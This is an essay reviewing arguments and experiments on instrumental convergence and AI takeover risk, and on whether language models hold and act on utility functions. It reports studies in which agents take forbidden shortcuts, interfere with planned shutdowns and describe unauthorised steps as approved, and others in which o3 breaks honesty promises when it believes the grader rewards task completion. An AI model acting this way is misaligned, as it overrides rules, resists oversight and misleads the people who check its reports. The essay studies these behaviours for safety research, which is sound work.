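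The usual informal argument is that developers will deploy misaligned machines and these machines will seek enough power to disempower humanity. Thorstad replies that a machine can be misaligned in trivial ways, such as by caring slightly too much about whether people drink green tea. The argument requires machines that give far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that value something else enough to outweigh it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined such a machine, which is told to cure cancer quickly and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs. Thorstad put the idea to the language model GPT-4o, which rejected it on moral grounds. He also discusses a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He points out that any current language model can explain why that is a mistake.

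A language model's correct explanation is some evidence about its goals, but a machine can understand an objection without giving it any weight. Tarsney gives a better reply, which is that if intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, and developers can't easily check a machine's goals before deploying it, they shouldn't be extremely confident that training has removed a default tendency. He leaves open how hard alignment will be, so his argument supports caution but doesn't establish Thorstad's third claim.

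Thorstad first objects that Turner's theorem concerns avoiding shutdown, while the catastrophe requires taking power from people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that patient optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense. The best answer is to use a theorem that is directly about resources, from Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model of regions.

He next objects to how the theorem counts states. He replaces Off with Dreamland, a network of nine linked states that the machine can never leave and where it only counts sheep. Shuffling the rewards now puts the highest one in Dreamland nine times out of twelve, so most reward functions favour going there. If this is a real prediction, builders have an easy remedy for machines that resist shutdown. If it isn't, because a sophisticated machine would recognise that all nine states are much the same, then the number of states was never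 good evidence about what the machine would do. A defender can take the second view and say that a paperclip maximiser gives all nine states the same low score. That seems right, but it relies on knowing the machine's goal, so the defender gives up the claim to predict what machines with unknown goals will do.

Thorstad's last objection is that an agent often couldn't easily have had the shuffled values. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could swap the numbers, but that doesn't mean he came close to being a robber. Adding blackmail and murder to the list multiplies the shuffles that favour crime without making him more likely to commit one. Krakovna and Kramar's extension partly answers this objection, since it considers only goals that fit the agent's training. It still needs an assumption about which of those goals training will tend to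 produce.

### The charge of incoherence

In *Instrumental convergence is incoherent* (October 2026), the forum writer Arepo argues that instrumental convergence has been too unclear to yield meaningful predictions and that its definition probably can't be fixed. Arepo places it among predictions that people made before they had evidence, few of which came true, and complains that AI safety researchers still rely on it to forecast AI takeovers. Arepo calls for a framework based more on observation.

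The definitions from Turner and colleagues and from Tarsney are precise enough to use in proofs, so "incoherent" is too strong. The complaint about prediction is stronger, since Tarsney himself finds that his definition often gives no answer. Experiments are needed to test whether current AI agents behave as the thesis suggests.

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin identifies a more specific gap in Bostrom's version. The argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and philosophers have proposed several. For a maximiser, the gap is easy to fill because an action promotes the machine's goal to the extent that it raises expected utility.

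### One open-ended goal, or several

More resources always help with an open-ended goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. If a machine's coded utility function sets such a goal, the argument that it will seek resources doesn't depend on drawing its desires at random or shuffling its rewards, so objections to those methods don't make the machine safer. *Against Instrumental Convergence* denies that most possible minds are utility maximisers in the usual sense, but grants that a maximiser would show convergent behaviour for most utility functions.

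*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes the inclusion of goal preservation on Bostrom's list of instrumental goals. It argues that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve a goal, because once the agent abandons the goal, it no longer has it. That may be right about what counts as irrational. But, as Bostrom argued, an AI that explicitly maximises a utility function judges the change before making it, using the goal it still has.

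Some objections do apply to a machine with a single open-ended goal. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help with many aims, but most people don't try to become one because it would take too much time and they might fail. A paperclip maximiser also has to weigh time and risk. If it has a 1% chance of overpowering people and would lose everything if it failed, it may do better to cooperate and wait. This protects people only while its odds are poor.

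Power can be useless to an AI with a single goal that isn't open-ended. Gallow's example is a machine whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve itself would delay the delivery.

The bank robbery example, by contrast, relies on the agent having other goals that outweigh the money. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make the same point with countries. A state that seeks power need not destroy its rivals, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere. These objections don't apply to a machine whose only goal is paperclips, or to every machine with several goals. A machine whose goals are paperclips and staples has no more reason to spare people, and in the valley example a small weight on human survival wasn't enough to save anyone.

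## Whether language models' choices fit a utility function

Developers don't write a utility function into a language model, but an observer can still offer the model many choices and check whether a fitted utility function explains what it picks, as economists do with people.

### Five hundred outcomes and a forced choice

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models' choices fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a kayak, becoming a fry cook at McDonald's, a 10% fall in global poverty and an asteroid strike that devastates the Earth. They showed 23 language models two outcomes at a time, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and told it to reply with only "A" or "B". Eighteen of the models were open (anyone can download their parameters) and five were proprietary. In most experiments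 they asked each question ten times, and they presented the outcomes in both orders because some models favour a particular position.

A model's answers to the same question can vary, so the researchers fitted a Thurstonian model, in which the utility of each outcome is a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability that the language model picks *x* over *y* is then

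P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) )

where Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If *x* has a mean of 1, *y* has a mean of 0 and both have a variance of 0.5, the formula gives Φ(1), or 84%. A computer searches for the means and variances that best reproduce the answers, and the researchers then test the result on pairs they left out of the fitting.

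The fit improved steadily as language models got larger. Larger models were more decisive, and their preferences contained fewer of the cycles that money pumps exploit. In the largest models, less than 1% of triples contained a cycle, compared with the 25% expected if each pairwise choice were made by coin toss.

The result on lotteries is more impressive because it could easily have failed. The distances between Thurstonian utilities come from how often a model's answers flip, which has no obvious connection with how the model treats risk. Mazeika and colleagues took lotteries such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, fitted a utility to each, and compared it with the lottery's expected utility, which is the average utility of its outcomes. The gap shrank as models became more capable. This was also true when models had to work out the probabilities themselves, for instance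 when an outcome depended on an election. The gap did not vanish in either case.

The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time, whereas a perfect maximiser with a perfectly fitted function would always name it.

### What the fitted functions contained

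Some of the fitted preferences were alarming. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

U(*N*) = *a* × ln(*N*) + *b*

where *N* is the number of lives, and looked for the numbers at which two curves gave equal utility. GPT-4o's curves implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. The model may deny having any such preference if someone asks it outright. It also put its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American.

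Small differences in fitted utility become large differences in these exchange rates because the formula uses a logarithm. If *a* is 1 for both countries, a gap of 2.3 between their values of *b* gives a rate of ten to one, and a gap of 3 gives twenty to one. Most of the fitted utilities lay between about −3 and 3, so a modest error in the fit could change a rate a great deal. The evidence for the direction of the preference is therefore stronger than the evidence for a rate of ten to one.

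Larger models gave lower utilities to outcomes in which an AI gains power by force, which is reassuring. They also gave lower utilities to having their strongest preferences reversed in future. Bostrom predicted this preference for a machine with a single explicit goal, but Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

The models in that study are now old, but the basic finding has held up. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) repeats the fitting procedure on seven newer models and four subjects, including countries and public policy. The fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of the held-out choices on average, and at least 88.9% for every combination of model and subject.

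In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models pairs of questions or work tasks and made each model start on the one it chose. This removed an obvious weakness of hypothetical choices, in which a model loses nothing by choosing something it will never receive, such as a kayak. Cycles were again rarer in more capable models, and preferences were stronger. The gap between a model's favourite and least favourite kinds of question typically corresponded to a 97% chance of picking the favourite.

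### What a good fit does and doesn't show

Five hundred outcomes make 124,750 pairs, and the Thurstonian model describes the choices within those pairs with 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each outcome. It also predicts choices that the researchers did not use to fit it. The model is therefore far better than the trivial utility function that gives a point to whatever an agent does, and its fit is worth taking seriously as a description of the language models' answers.

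It is much less clear whose preferences the answers express. Mazeika and colleagues also told a language model to answer as particular politicians and fitted utilities to those answers. The utilities for Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez correlated at 0.98, while those for Sanders and Donald Trump correlated at only 0.13. One network can therefore produce many orderly utility functions, depending on which character the prompt tells it to play. The assistant that answers when the prompt names nobody may be another such character.

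Consistent answers can also come from knowledge rather than preferences. A model with accurate population figures for American cities will pick the larger of any two without ever producing a cycle, but this doesn't show a preference for large cities. Similarly, a model could rank outcomes by how good people generally think they are.

Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes on the networks' internal states to predict the utility of each outcome. In larger models, the probes did nearly as well as the full Thurstonian fit. This shows that the network contains information about the ranking, but a probe might also find city populations there. Finding the information doesn't establish that the network uses it to choose, as it would have to if it had a coded utility function.

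Averaging over the two orders also hides a model's tendency to choose by position. In close comparisons, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" and Claude 3.5 Sonnet "B", whatever the options were. A model that always answers "A" picks the kayak when the kayak comes first and the horse when the horse comes first, so the average is 50% for each. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the model's way of expressing indifference when the prompt doesn't allow it to say so. Their evidence is that averaging made the fitted utilities predict held-out choices markedly better.

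Their reading of a 50% average as indifference is plausible, but the average fits equally well with a preferential gap, as in Thornley's example of the egg and the album. Forcing choices and averaging them gives the same number in both cases. To tell the two apart, a researcher would have to add a small bonus to one option and see whether the model starts to favour it consistently, as an indifferent agent would.

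The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini stayed much the same when the researchers varied other features of the prompt. They tested seven languages, several phrasings and labels, deliberate typing errors, and long stretches of unrelated software logs.

### One ordering or several

The Thurstonian model treats inconsistent answers as noise around a single ranking. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tested that assumption on seven open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, using four tasks with 50 items each. In the two judgement tasks, the models chose which of two jokes is funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit (from the Moral Machine, a survey about self-driving cars). In the two factual tasks, they chose which city has more people and which isotope has the longer half-life.

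Their test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose a model picks A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. If each item has a fixed score and the same kind of independent noise affects every score, the model must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 60% of the time, there is a deficit of 0.2. In general, for items in order of their average win rates, the deficit of a triple is

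max( max(P(A over B), P(B over C)) − P(A over C), 0 )

Some deficit will appear by chance in any finite set of answers. The researchers therefore simulated 1,000 sets of answers in which the chance of picking one item over another depended only on the gap between their average win rates. The real deficits were larger than the simulated ones in nearly every case. They were still too large to explain by chance when the researchers analyzed each combination of wording and presentation order separately, so pooling different prompts did not cause them.

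One example comes from GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI. It chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman. But when choosing between the athlete and the old woman, it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that such a model switches between several rankings, each consistent in itself. Suppose it uses the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB equally often. It then picks A over B two times in three, B over C two times in three and C over A two times in three, a perfect cycle, although it never uses an inconsistent ranking. (The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in voting in 1785.) They turned the idea into a formula,

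P(*i* over *j*) = Σ π_k × [ α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) × logistic(θ_ik − θ_jk) ]

where π_k is how often the model uses ranking *k*, θ_ik is the score of item *i* in that ranking, and α_k is the chance that the model just tosses a coin. The logistic function, like Φ, turns a difference in scores into a probability.

In most cases, the mixture predicted held-out choices at least as well as a single ranking did, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine and half-lives. But in 9 of the 28 combinations of model and task, one ranking was enough or very nearly enough. Google's Gemma 4 31B needed one ranking for the Moral Machine, half-lives and populations, and about three for jokes. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five for the Moral Machine, where the maximum the fit allowed was five.

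The factual tasks show that an extra ranking is not necessarily a separate set of values. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third among the 50 cities in two of its rankings and forty-first in the one it used most. That disagreement comes from confusion about Denver, and some of the disagreement on moral questions could also come from confusion.

A mixture of rankings can't fully explain the failures either. Gemma 4 31B's answers on the Moral Machine failed the transitivity test even though a single ranking described them best, so something other than independent noise or a mixture must have caused that failure. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell a mixture from noise that affects several comparisons together.

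### Whether this refutes the Thurstonian fit

Chawla and colleagues' result challenges models like the one in *Utility Engineering* less than they suggest. Their test assumes that the same kind of noise affects every item, whereas Mazeika and colleagues gave each outcome its own variance. Take the two outcomes from the earlier example, with means of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, and add a third with a mean of −0.5 and a variance of 8.5. The Thurstonian formula predicts that a model will pick the first outcome over the second in 84% of cases, the second over the third in 57%, and the first over the third in 69%. Strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 84% for the last pair, so a single ranking with unequal noise can fail the test.

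In the Thurstonian formula, the outcome with the higher mean always wins more than half the time, so majority choices never form a cycle like the one among the athlete, the executive and the old woman. Such cycles are therefore evidence against a single ranking, and it matters how common they are.

How consistent a model's choices look depends partly on which items it compares. Almost any sensible system will rank an asteroid strike below a kayak and a kayak below a large fall in poverty, so a varied list contains many triples that are easy to rank consistently. Choosing which of 50 strangers to sacrifice involves far more comparisons between nearly equal options.

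### Dollar valuations

A utility function used to weigh risks or prices needs consistent distances between options as well as an order. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested these distances in dollars. They gave six models a short description of a user's preferences and had them estimate what that user would pay for flights, apartments and hotel rooms. The study therefore tests how well a model represents someone else's utility function rather than what the model itself prefers.

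The researchers asked how much the user would pay at most for an item. They also presented two offers at listed prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them. They assumed that the utility of an offer is the item's value minus its price, so answers to the first kind of question imply answers to the second.

Suppose flight A costs $200 and flight B costs $300, and the model says the user would pay up to $250 for A and up to $400 for B. The user would then gain $50 from A and $100 from B, so B is better by $50. Asked to compare the offers directly, the model should say that B could cost $50 more and still be as good as A. If it says that B would have to be $20 cheaper to match A, the two answers differ by $70, which is 28% of the average price, and B is the better offer under the first answer but A is under the second.

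The other consistency test uses only direct comparisons. If the model rates C as $30 better than A and B as $40 better than C, it should rate B as $70 better than A. An answer of $50 is off by $20.

Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers, so that random variation would not count as inconsistency. The table gives the range across the six models.

| Test | Comparisons per model | Statistically clear disagreement | Clear reversal of the preferred offer |
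|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum payments against direct comparison | 48 | 42% to 88% | 2% to 13% |
| Sum of steps against direct comparison | 96 | 6% to 69% | 0% to 4% |

The researchers also looked for the single set of dollar values that best fitted all of a model's answers. The typical remaining error was 1.6% to 6.1% of the price for flights and apartments, and 18.9% to 44.9% for hotels. They conclude that a single utility function cannot faithfully summarise such judgements. The hotel results support this, but the conclusion is too strong for flights and apartments, since an error of 2% or 3% would be good enough for many purposes. Nobody has yet asked people the same questions in this study's format, and what people say they would pay is also known to depend on how someone asks.

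### Tests of the axioms

Tak and colleagues tested the rational-choice axioms of completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence one at a time. They found that models complied more when they reasoned in writing before answering. Some of the tests gave the model a clear goal. Passing one of those shows that the model can pursue a goal it was just given, but not that it already had a stable preference.

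In their experiments with emotion, a model prompted to show mild fear never chose to gamble, while its compliance with the axioms fell only modestly. Its choices stayed fairly consistent but fitted a different utility function. As with the politicians, the utility function seems to depend on both the model and its prompt.

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, asked twelve models to choose between investment portfolios, each with an expected return and a level of risk. No model favoured a portfolio with both a lower return and a higher risk. Scores for transitivity ran from 0.857, for Claude 4.5 Haiku, to a perfect 1. (A high score for "completeness" in this study means only that the model replied with one of the labels on offer, so it has no bearing on preferential gaps.)

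The models did worse when something irrelevant changed. When offered the same portfolio under two labels, A and B, most of them chose one label nearly every time. This is harmless, and it supports the idea that the models express indifference by giving a fixed answer. Adding a third portfolio, worse than both others, also shifted the odds between the original two. Gemma 4 31B's score on this test corresponds to a roughly fifteenfold change in the odds. Such a shift usually doesn't change which portfolio the model chooses, because odds of 1,000 to 1 only fall to about 65 to 1, but it can change a close decision.

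Models' moral choices look less consistent. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five models which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs violated seven principles, including loyalty and sanctity. Each model faced 12 sets of comparisons, one for each combination of six severity levels and two presentation orders. In 36 of the 60 sets, the majority choices fitted a single ranking of the principles. Only 8 sets did so when the researchers required at least 90% of the choices in every pair to follow the ranking.

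Reversing the order of the options changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases. When Wasson and colleagues averaged over all 12 sets, as many studies do, four of the five models now had a ranking with no violations. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of the model's rankings from individual sets. This mismatch is the strongest reason to be careful with averaged utilities, since a function can describe the average well without describing the model's choices in any situation it actually faces. Some of the variation may be reasonable, because the wrongs differed in severity from set to set.

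### Where the studies conflict

Mazeika and colleagues' cycle rate of below 1% and Wasson and colleagues' 60% success rate can both be right, because the first counts triples and the second counts whole sets of seven principles, each of which contains 35 triples. If 1% of triples were cycles and they occurred independently, about 0.99³⁵ = 70% of sets would contain no cycle. By the same calculation, a 60% success rate implies that about 1.5% of triples were cycles. Cycles tend to cluster, so the true rate is probably somewhat higher, but still far below the 25% that random choices would produce. Random choices would give a consistent ranking of all seven principles only about once in 400 sets.

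The studies by Ford and Mazeika don't conflict much either. A model can rank outcomes consistently in one format and still give dollar amounts that don't match across two formats, just as a person may always know which of two flats is nicer without being able to price either one consistently.

Chawla and Wasson disagree about mixtures of rankings. Wasson and colleagues tested whether each set of choices could come from a model that switches between consistent rankings, and only 13 of 60 sets passed. The test is demanding because a model can fail it even when its majority choices fit a single ranking. For example, if a model picks A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time, then at least 80% of its rankings must put A above B and B above C, so it must pick A over C at least 80% of the time. If it does so only 70% of the time, it fails. Any mixture that Chawla's formula can describe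 would pass, so none can exactly reproduce the choices in the 47 sets that failed. A mixture might still predict those choices better than a single ranking does, which is all that Chawla and colleagues measured.

The models also differed in whether they reasoned before answering. Wasson's and Buchanan's did not, and Tak's results suggest that reasoning would have made them more consistent. But DeepSeek-R1 14B did reason, and it still needed more rankings than any other model for the Moral Machine.

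A single utility function summarizes large models' stated preferences well when the options differ clearly and the question format stays the same. It summarizes them poorly for close moral choices, and for amounts of money when the format changes.

### Training a model towards a chosen function

Two of these teams also tried to change the fitted function. Mazeika and colleagues simulated a citizens' assembly by having a language model play people with profiles from the US census. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B to give the assembly's answers. The trained model's agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions was 90.6%, up from 73.2% before training.

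Buchanan and Foster trained the same model towards a formula. They described each portfolio's utility as

V = expected return − β × R

where R is the variance of the return plus the square of the expected return, and a larger β means a stronger dislike of risk. The untrained model had a β of about 0.009. They chose targets of 0.0001, which is almost indifferent to risk, and 0.0045, and the trained model's choices matched both closely.

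Developers can therefore pick a utility function over simple written options and train a model to answer as if it had that function. This gives them more control than assistant training alone. But the function in these experiments only scores short descriptions in a prompt, each a few words or a pair of numbers. A paperclip maximiser would also need to connect its descriptions to real paperclips and act on the result.

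## Whether language models act to bring about what they prefer

A paperclip maximiser is dangerous because it acts on its ranking of outcomes. Language models also rank outcomes fairly consistently when asked, but they may not act on those rankings, just as a person can have firm views on which charities do the most good and never give to any of them. Researchers have looked for signs that models do act on their rankings, such as working harder for outcomes they rank highly, pursuing one aim steadily over a long task, or breaking rules to achieve it.

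### Offering a model what it prefers

The most direct test is in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, by Yujun Zhou and Christopher Ackerman. They fitted a utility function to each of seven models' choices and used it to rank outcomes by preference. The models then wrote persuasive essays, grant proposal abstracts, and technical incident reports, and translated from Chinese. Each model was told that it was in a competition and that, if its piece won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving 1,000 people of one nationality from terminal illness. Each model did each task twice, once for an outcome from the top third of its ranking and once for an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models then judged which piece was better, without seeing which outcome was at stake.

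Over 8,400 pairs, the piece written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, leaving out ties. The 95% confidence interval ran from 48.7% to 53.6%, so the result is indistinguishable from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear effect.

Zhou and Ackerman changed the prompt in other ways to check whether the judges could tell good writing from bad and whether the models could write any better. Pieces written with an added plea that stressed the importance of the competition and the need for good work won 76.8% of the time. Calling the model "world-class" instead of "skilled" gave a win rate of 61.2%. A harmful prize made the writing worse, and those pieces won only 40.5% of the time against pieces written for no stated prize. The plea also made the incident reports about 66 words longer, whereas a preferred prize added fewer than two words.

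If the judges saw no difference between work done for high and low prizes, that would not by itself rule out a maximiser. Suppose careful work raises the chance of winning from 20% to 30%. Taking care adds 1 unit of expected utility if the prize is worth 10, and 0.1 if it is worth 1. A maximiser that loses no utility by taking care would do so in both cases.

Even when offered the chance to save 1,000 lives, the models wrote no better than they did in a competition with no stated prize, although their response to the plea had shown that they could. A maximiser that valued those lives and believed the offer would have made the extra effort.

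However, the models may not have believed the offer. They wrote differently when the prizes were harmful, so they did respond to what the prompt said about the sponsor. But developers train models to avoid helping with harm, and that training could change a model's writing even if the model thinks the sponsor is fictional. Letting the models reason before they wrote the essays made no difference. Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models, because of the cost.

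Preferences could also affect what a model chooses without affecting how hard it works. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* describes an experiment by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences predicted their donation advice and their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks. An agent that spends a charity's budget repeatedly chooses where the money goes, so its preferences among countries could matter a great deal even if no reward would make it write a better essay.

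### Steady pursuit or a hot mess

Writing one short text doesn't require a model to keep to an aim for long. In a long job, many different steps have to serve the same end, so steady pursuit of a goal should be easier to recognise there. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether models' failures look like consistent pursuit of the wrong goal or like unpredictable blunders. They had each model answer the same question many times and split its error into two parts:

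error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter around their own average. The mean squared error is the squared bias plus the variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always outputs 13 has a bias of 3 and no variance, so its error is 9. A model that outputs 7 half the time and 13 half the time has no bias but a variance of 9, so its error is also 9. A model that alternates between 11 and 15 has a bias of 3 and a variance of 4, so its error is 13.

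Their main measure, error-incoherence, is the variance divided by the error. It is 0 for the first model, 1 for the second and 4/13, or about 31%, for the third. (For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.)

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025, on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, which could explain this, so the researchers also compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. The longer attempts had clearly higher error-incoherence but about the same accuracy. However, giving a model a larger reasoning budget reduced its error-incoherence somewhat.

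Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their errors on easy questions were more consistent than those of smaller models. On the hardest questions, their errors tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues take the results to suggest that future AIs will sometimes cause something like industrial accidents, but are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

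That forecast goes beyond what the measure can show, which is how repeatable failures are. In the programming tasks, each unit test, a small automatic check of the code, counts as 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. If an agent passes a test with probability *p*, the squared bias is (1 − *p*)², the variance is *p*(1 − *p*) and the error is 1 − *p*. The error-incoherence on that test is therefore *p*. An agent that fails in one run out of ten scores 90%, whether it made a random slip or carried out a plan to sabotage one run in ten. A goal is also only one possible reason for repeatable failures. A model with a false belief about chemistry, for example, may give the same wrong answer every time, and its error would then be pure bias.

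Models have also become much better at long tasks since 2025. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures this with a time horizon, which is the length of task a model has a 50% chance of completing. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains that researchers estimate this by timing human experts on a range of tasks and comparing those times with the model's success rate. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took human contractors eight hours or less. In November 2026, METR reported that public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, compared with about one hour in March 2025.

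If the risk of a mistake that ruins the task is the same for every hour of human work, a one-hour horizon means a 50% risk per hour and a 27-hour horizon means about 2.5%. The newer models must therefore be far better at keeping each step directed at the same goal. This doesn't contradict Hägele and colleagues, who measured how consistent failures are, not how often they happen. A recent model's failures on very long tasks may be as inconsistent as those of earlier models. But people can't rely on AIs failing at long tasks before they achieve anything. METR's tasks come with a goal, so finishing one shows that a model can pursue an aim somebody gave it, not that it has a lasting aim of its own.

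### Taking shortcuts

A goal given by a user can be enough to make resources useful to a model. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested whether models act on such incentives. Critics of instrumental convergence have asked for this kind of observation. The study used seven office and computing tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut. The shortcuts included taking resources set aside for others and interfering with a planned shutdown. The prompt never suggested the shortcut, and the model could find it only by exploring its environment.

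Each task came in eight versions. The rules forbade the shortcut in most of them. Other versions left the rules vague, permitted the shortcut, raised the stakes or blocked the official procedure. Ten models attempted every version three times, and they took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%). Two Gemini models accounted for two thirds of those 86 runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut.

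Blocking the official procedure had the largest effect. In the basic version, with the procedure open and the shortcut forbidden, models took the shortcut in 4 of 210 runs. When the shortcut was the only way to finish the task, they took it in 37 of 210, a rise of 15.7 percentage points, but they still usually left the task unfinished. In most of the shortcut cases that the researchers confirmed by reading the records, the model had tried the official procedure first.

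The versions that permitted the shortcut give the clearest evidence about motive. Models used it in about 8% of runs when it helped with the task and about 0.5% when it didn't, so they were responding to its usefulness rather than trying every tool they found.

But telling the models that success was critical made no difference, and adding that their own existence was at stake made almost none. This is some evidence against the idea that they were maximising expected utility. A machine that cared only about its task would take the shortcut whatever the stakes, because multiplying all its utilities by ten doesn't change which action is best. These models usually followed the rules, so something besides the task affected their choices. If they had been weighing the value of success against the rules, higher stakes should have made them break the rules more often. As in the writing competition,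 a statement that an outcome mattered more did little to change what the models did.

Small changes to the instructions, by contrast, had a large effect. In a follow-up on three tasks where the official procedure was blocked, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Adding either a reminder of the policy or an approved way to report the problem cut this to 4 of 18. The samples are small, but a machine that put finishing its task above everything else would not have abandoned the shortcut so readily.

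In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) explain why comparisons like these matter by likening research on AI scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. The ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, such as a chimpanzee that signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, he found that the trainers had unconsciously prompted its signs. Summerfield and colleagues call for proper controls and less talk of what AI systems want or intend.

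Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a study in which models often sabotaged a shutdown command during a set of maths problems, and a later analysis that traced much of this behaviour to unclear instructions. In their own experiment, which has better controls, they found no direct evidence of strategic planning against users. Some models described an unauthorised step as approved in their final reports, but this doesn't prove that they meant to deceive anyone. The experiment shows that some agents will break rules to complete an assigned task. It doesn't test whether agents with many different final goals would seek the same resources, which is Bostrom's thesis.

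### Reward as a training signal and reward as a goal

Models could also acquire an aim of their own during training. Reward is an obvious candidate, since developers repeatedly adjust a model towards behaviour that earns it. But a model needn't come to seek reward if, as Turner argued in *Reward is not the optimization target*, reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. One game-playing program earned reward for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to run right instead of seeking the coin, and it didn't need a concept of reward to do so.

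By the same reasoning, a tendency to think about reward grows only if the network has such thoughts during training and they help it score well. A small game-playing network has no such thoughts, but a large language model has read about graders, the automatic processes that score a model's work in training, and can reason about what they check. So Turner's argument doesn't rule out reward-seeking in language models, and researchers have to look for it.

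A model that does what its grader rewards and one that does what its developers intend behave identically wherever the reward matches the developers' intentions, so ordinary behaviour won't reveal which kind a model is. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found a way to tell them apart by changing what models believed about their graders and looking for a change in behaviour.

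They began with harmless matters of programming style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts, according to which the grader rewards double quotation marks and users prefer single ones. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Both copies then did ordinary programming tasks, and the researchers compared how often they used double quotation marks:

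gap = rate(grader wants double, users want single) − rate(grader wants single, users want double)

If the first copy uses double quotation marks 80% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed its users would have a negative gap. The conflict between the grader's and the users' preferences matters because a model that learned only what the grader liked might assume that users liked it too, and follow the grader to please them. The researchers taught the preferences through training rather than the prompt because a model may recognise a stated preference as a test.

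Researchers tested the method on three versions of an open model, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified which of these each version had learned to please.

Højmark and colleagues then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The models' tendency to side with the grader, averaged over 14 programming tests, rose during the run. Their responses to pairs of other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed comparatively little.

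A more serious test made the model choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest and breaking it to finish a task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents say the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

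The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so nearly all the change came from the documents about honesty. It behaved much more honestly once it believed that honesty earned reward. A reliable grader could therefore help keep the model honest, but the result is a reason to doubt that it would stay honest without one.

This is strong evidence that beliefs about reward can control behaviour, at least in programming tasks like those the model trained on. But it doesn't refute Turner's prediction, which was only that deep reinforcement learning would not produce agents that care about reward above all. Højmark and colleagues call a model reward-seeking to the degree that its beliefs about the grader guide what it does, and they treat that degree as varying between settings. Their measure also doesn't distinguish seeking approval for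 its own sake from seeking it to protect some other aim. Unlike finished products, the versions of o3 had no safety training, but the researchers also found the effect in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, whose behaviour shifted by 33 points on average in the grader's favour. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted by 86 points.

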